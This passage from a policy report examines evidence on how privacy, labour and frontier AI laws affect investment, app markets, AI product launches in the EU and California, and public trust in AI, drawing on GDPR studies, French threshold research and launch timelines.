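That pattern makes the law a likely cause, because those are the companies it burdened most. The size of the effect is less certain. Investment outside Europe rose slightly at the same time, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts it twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. Both changes would matter for Europe's competitive position, but the EU itself would have lost less than the gap suggests.

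A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors became less active in the EU, though they partly made up for this by joining deals that European investors led. ITIF (2025), the think tank to which Mueller's centre belongs, put the fall in American investment at 13%.

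*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found a larger effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

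Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been removing outdated apps and apps without privacy policies from its store, after announcing minimum technical standards in December 2017. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied there too.

The objection seriously weakens the estimate of a third, but some effect remains. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Google's cleaning could not explain those answers. However, the survey covered only one country, and some developers may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway.

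French labour law offers a different kind of test, because companies that reach 50 employees take on many new duties, including a larger works council, profit sharing with staff and stricter redundancy procedures. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than the general trend predicted. They also responded less to growing demand for their products, apparently because expanding would have brought them under the rules.

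They estimated from this pattern that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5.7%. The drop near the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figure depends on their model of how companies decide to grow. Most of the lost innovation was incremental.

### Why these results may not carry over to frontier rules

Frontier rules apply to very few companies, whereas the GDPR applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google. The safety chapter of the EU's code concerned between 5 and 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

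California's recent privacy rules show how much the total cost of a regulation depends on the number of companies it covers. The state's economists expected a required risk assessment to take a company 120 hours and cost $6,768. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that their highest estimate of the total first-year cost was $354 million, which implies about 52,000 companies. If only 15 companies were covered, the same assessment would cost about $100,000 in total. A frontier developer's assessment takes far longer, but 15 developers would each have to spend more than $23 million to reach $354 million.

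Whether a company can afford to comply also depends on its size. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that frontier developers have the resources to bear the cost and legal uncertainty of a demanding safety review. The new companies that lost the most investment after the GDPR lacked those resources.

The GDPR also restricted targeted advertising, which many apps sold to make money. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. SB 53 does not restrict what a developer may charge for or whom it may sell to. The EU rules come closer, since the Commission can order a dangerous model off the market.

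The French result applies better in one respect, since a threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. A developer could stop training just short of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but it seems very unlikely to hold its revenue under $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework.

These differences suggest that frontier rules do less economic damage than the earlier laws, but also make the damage harder to detect. A study of a dozen companies can't separate a law's effect from one company's bad year. It would also miss any harm to the firms that build on those companies' models.

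### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness in technology has deeper causes than its digital laws. European start-ups face different languages, laws and customers as soon as they expand abroad, and they have less access to venture capital. Harsh bankruptcy rules in many countries can burden founders for years after a company fails, which discourages people from starting companies. Bradford adds that the United States has been much better at attracting talented immigrants.

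The order of events supports her. Amazon, Google and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR took effect, so the law cannot be the reason none of them was European.

Venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the follow-up study. Even if the GDPR had reduced all European venture investment by 13%, rather than only the part from America, Europe's average without the law would have been about 0.23%.

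Bradford argues about the relative importance of the causes but does not measure how much each contributes. The causes also interact. NBER notes that European start-ups rely on American investors to make up for the shortage of funding at home, and these investors pulled back after 2018. A given compliance cost does more harm to a company that struggles to raise money. Her explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt that repealing digital laws would close the gap, but it does not show that those laws are harmless.

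### Have developers left California or withheld models?

Companies move their headquarters for many reasons, and the timing of a move alone rarely shows why it happened. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a state law about gender identity in schools. The following month he endorsed SB 1047, California's frontier AI bill.

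A developer would gain little under SB 53 from leaving California if it still sells to Californians. New York's law explicitly applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The leading developers continued to release models in California after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, Anthropic gave another model, Mythos, only to selected partners because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. This restriction was not specific to California.

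These releases count against the prediction that a frontier law would quickly drive products out of California. They are weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and a duty of care. They also can't show whether a company has decided to build its next laboratory elsewhere, because such decisions take years to become visible and SB 53 has applied for eleven months.

### AI products that reached the EU late

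Delays in Europe are easier to document, because companies announce launch dates for each region. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | 18 months | Mainly GDPR |
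| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None named |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

Europeans waited up to eighteen months for these products, so the claim that EU law can delay AI is true. The companies blamed laws that protect personal data and competition. Apple, for example, said the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that endangered users' privacy. None of the companies blamed a requirement to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

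Four of the five products had already launched in the EU when the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Sora was also late in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and Europeans got it on the same day as Americans. This was the first major test of the prediction, but a single launch proves little, especially a year before the Commission could impose fines.

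Data protection concerns were also behind Meta's 2024 decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU. European businesses still have reason to worry about the combined effect of these laws. A product delay caused by the GDPR sets them back as much as one caused by the AI Act, and each additional law gives the product company's lawyers more to check.

### Investment since the rules took effect

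Investors continued to put large sums into California companies. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, estimated that AI companies worldwide raised roughly $200 billion in 2025, about three-quarters more than in 2024. More than half went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic raised $30 billion.

Europe received far less investment, but its leading developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing chips, supplied €1.3 billion of it. Two months earlier, ASML's chief executive had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. He evidently objected to the rules but did not consider them a reason to avoid investing in a company they covered.

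Europe's share of the world's AI investment is still small, at about 7.5% according to Digital Watch.

This evidence cannot establish that the rules had no effect. Investors were responding to a boom in demand for AI and might have put even more into California or Paris without the new laws. The investment totals do rule out the strongest predictions, such as the executives' warning in 2023 that investors would withdraw their capital from Europe. To detect a smaller effect, economists would need to compare similar developers on either side of a regulatory threshold, and there are hardly enough such developers to do so.

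### Do safety rules raise trust and adoption?

Supporters of regulation predict that people and businesses will use AI more if the law makes it safer. Von der Leyen relied on this prediction in Paris. It deserves the same scrutiny as the prediction that companies will leave.

Surveys support only part of the argument that regulation increases trust in AI and its use. In 2025 researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought that AI needed regulation. But people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries, which include those with the most developed AI laws. Income, age and experience with technology may explain the difference. People who want regulation would also not necessarily use AI more once it was regulated.

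Janßen and colleagues found that apps launched after the GDPR took effect had more users on average, and that apps collected less personal data. The researchers attribute the larger user numbers to higher costs, which left only apps with the prospect of many users worth launching, although a supporter of regulation could see the findings as proof of trust. They also estimated that total use would fall by almost a third. They cite other studies in which the customers a company kept under the GDPR became more valuable to it, making up for those it lost. This benefits the company, but it could come from better data about those customers rather than greater trust.

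IAPP reported that investment in European privacy and security start-ups rose by 50% after the GDPR. The law created business for these companies, but much of what they sell is help with obeying it, so part of their revenue is other companies' compliance cost.

A fair test for frontier models would compare how fast similar businesses adopted AI with and without a safety law, or check whether buyers preferred models that had passed outside tests. SB 53 and the EU code are too recent for such long-term results. Supporters can so far show only that a benefit from trust is plausible, while opponents can point to measured losses under broader laws such as the GDPR.
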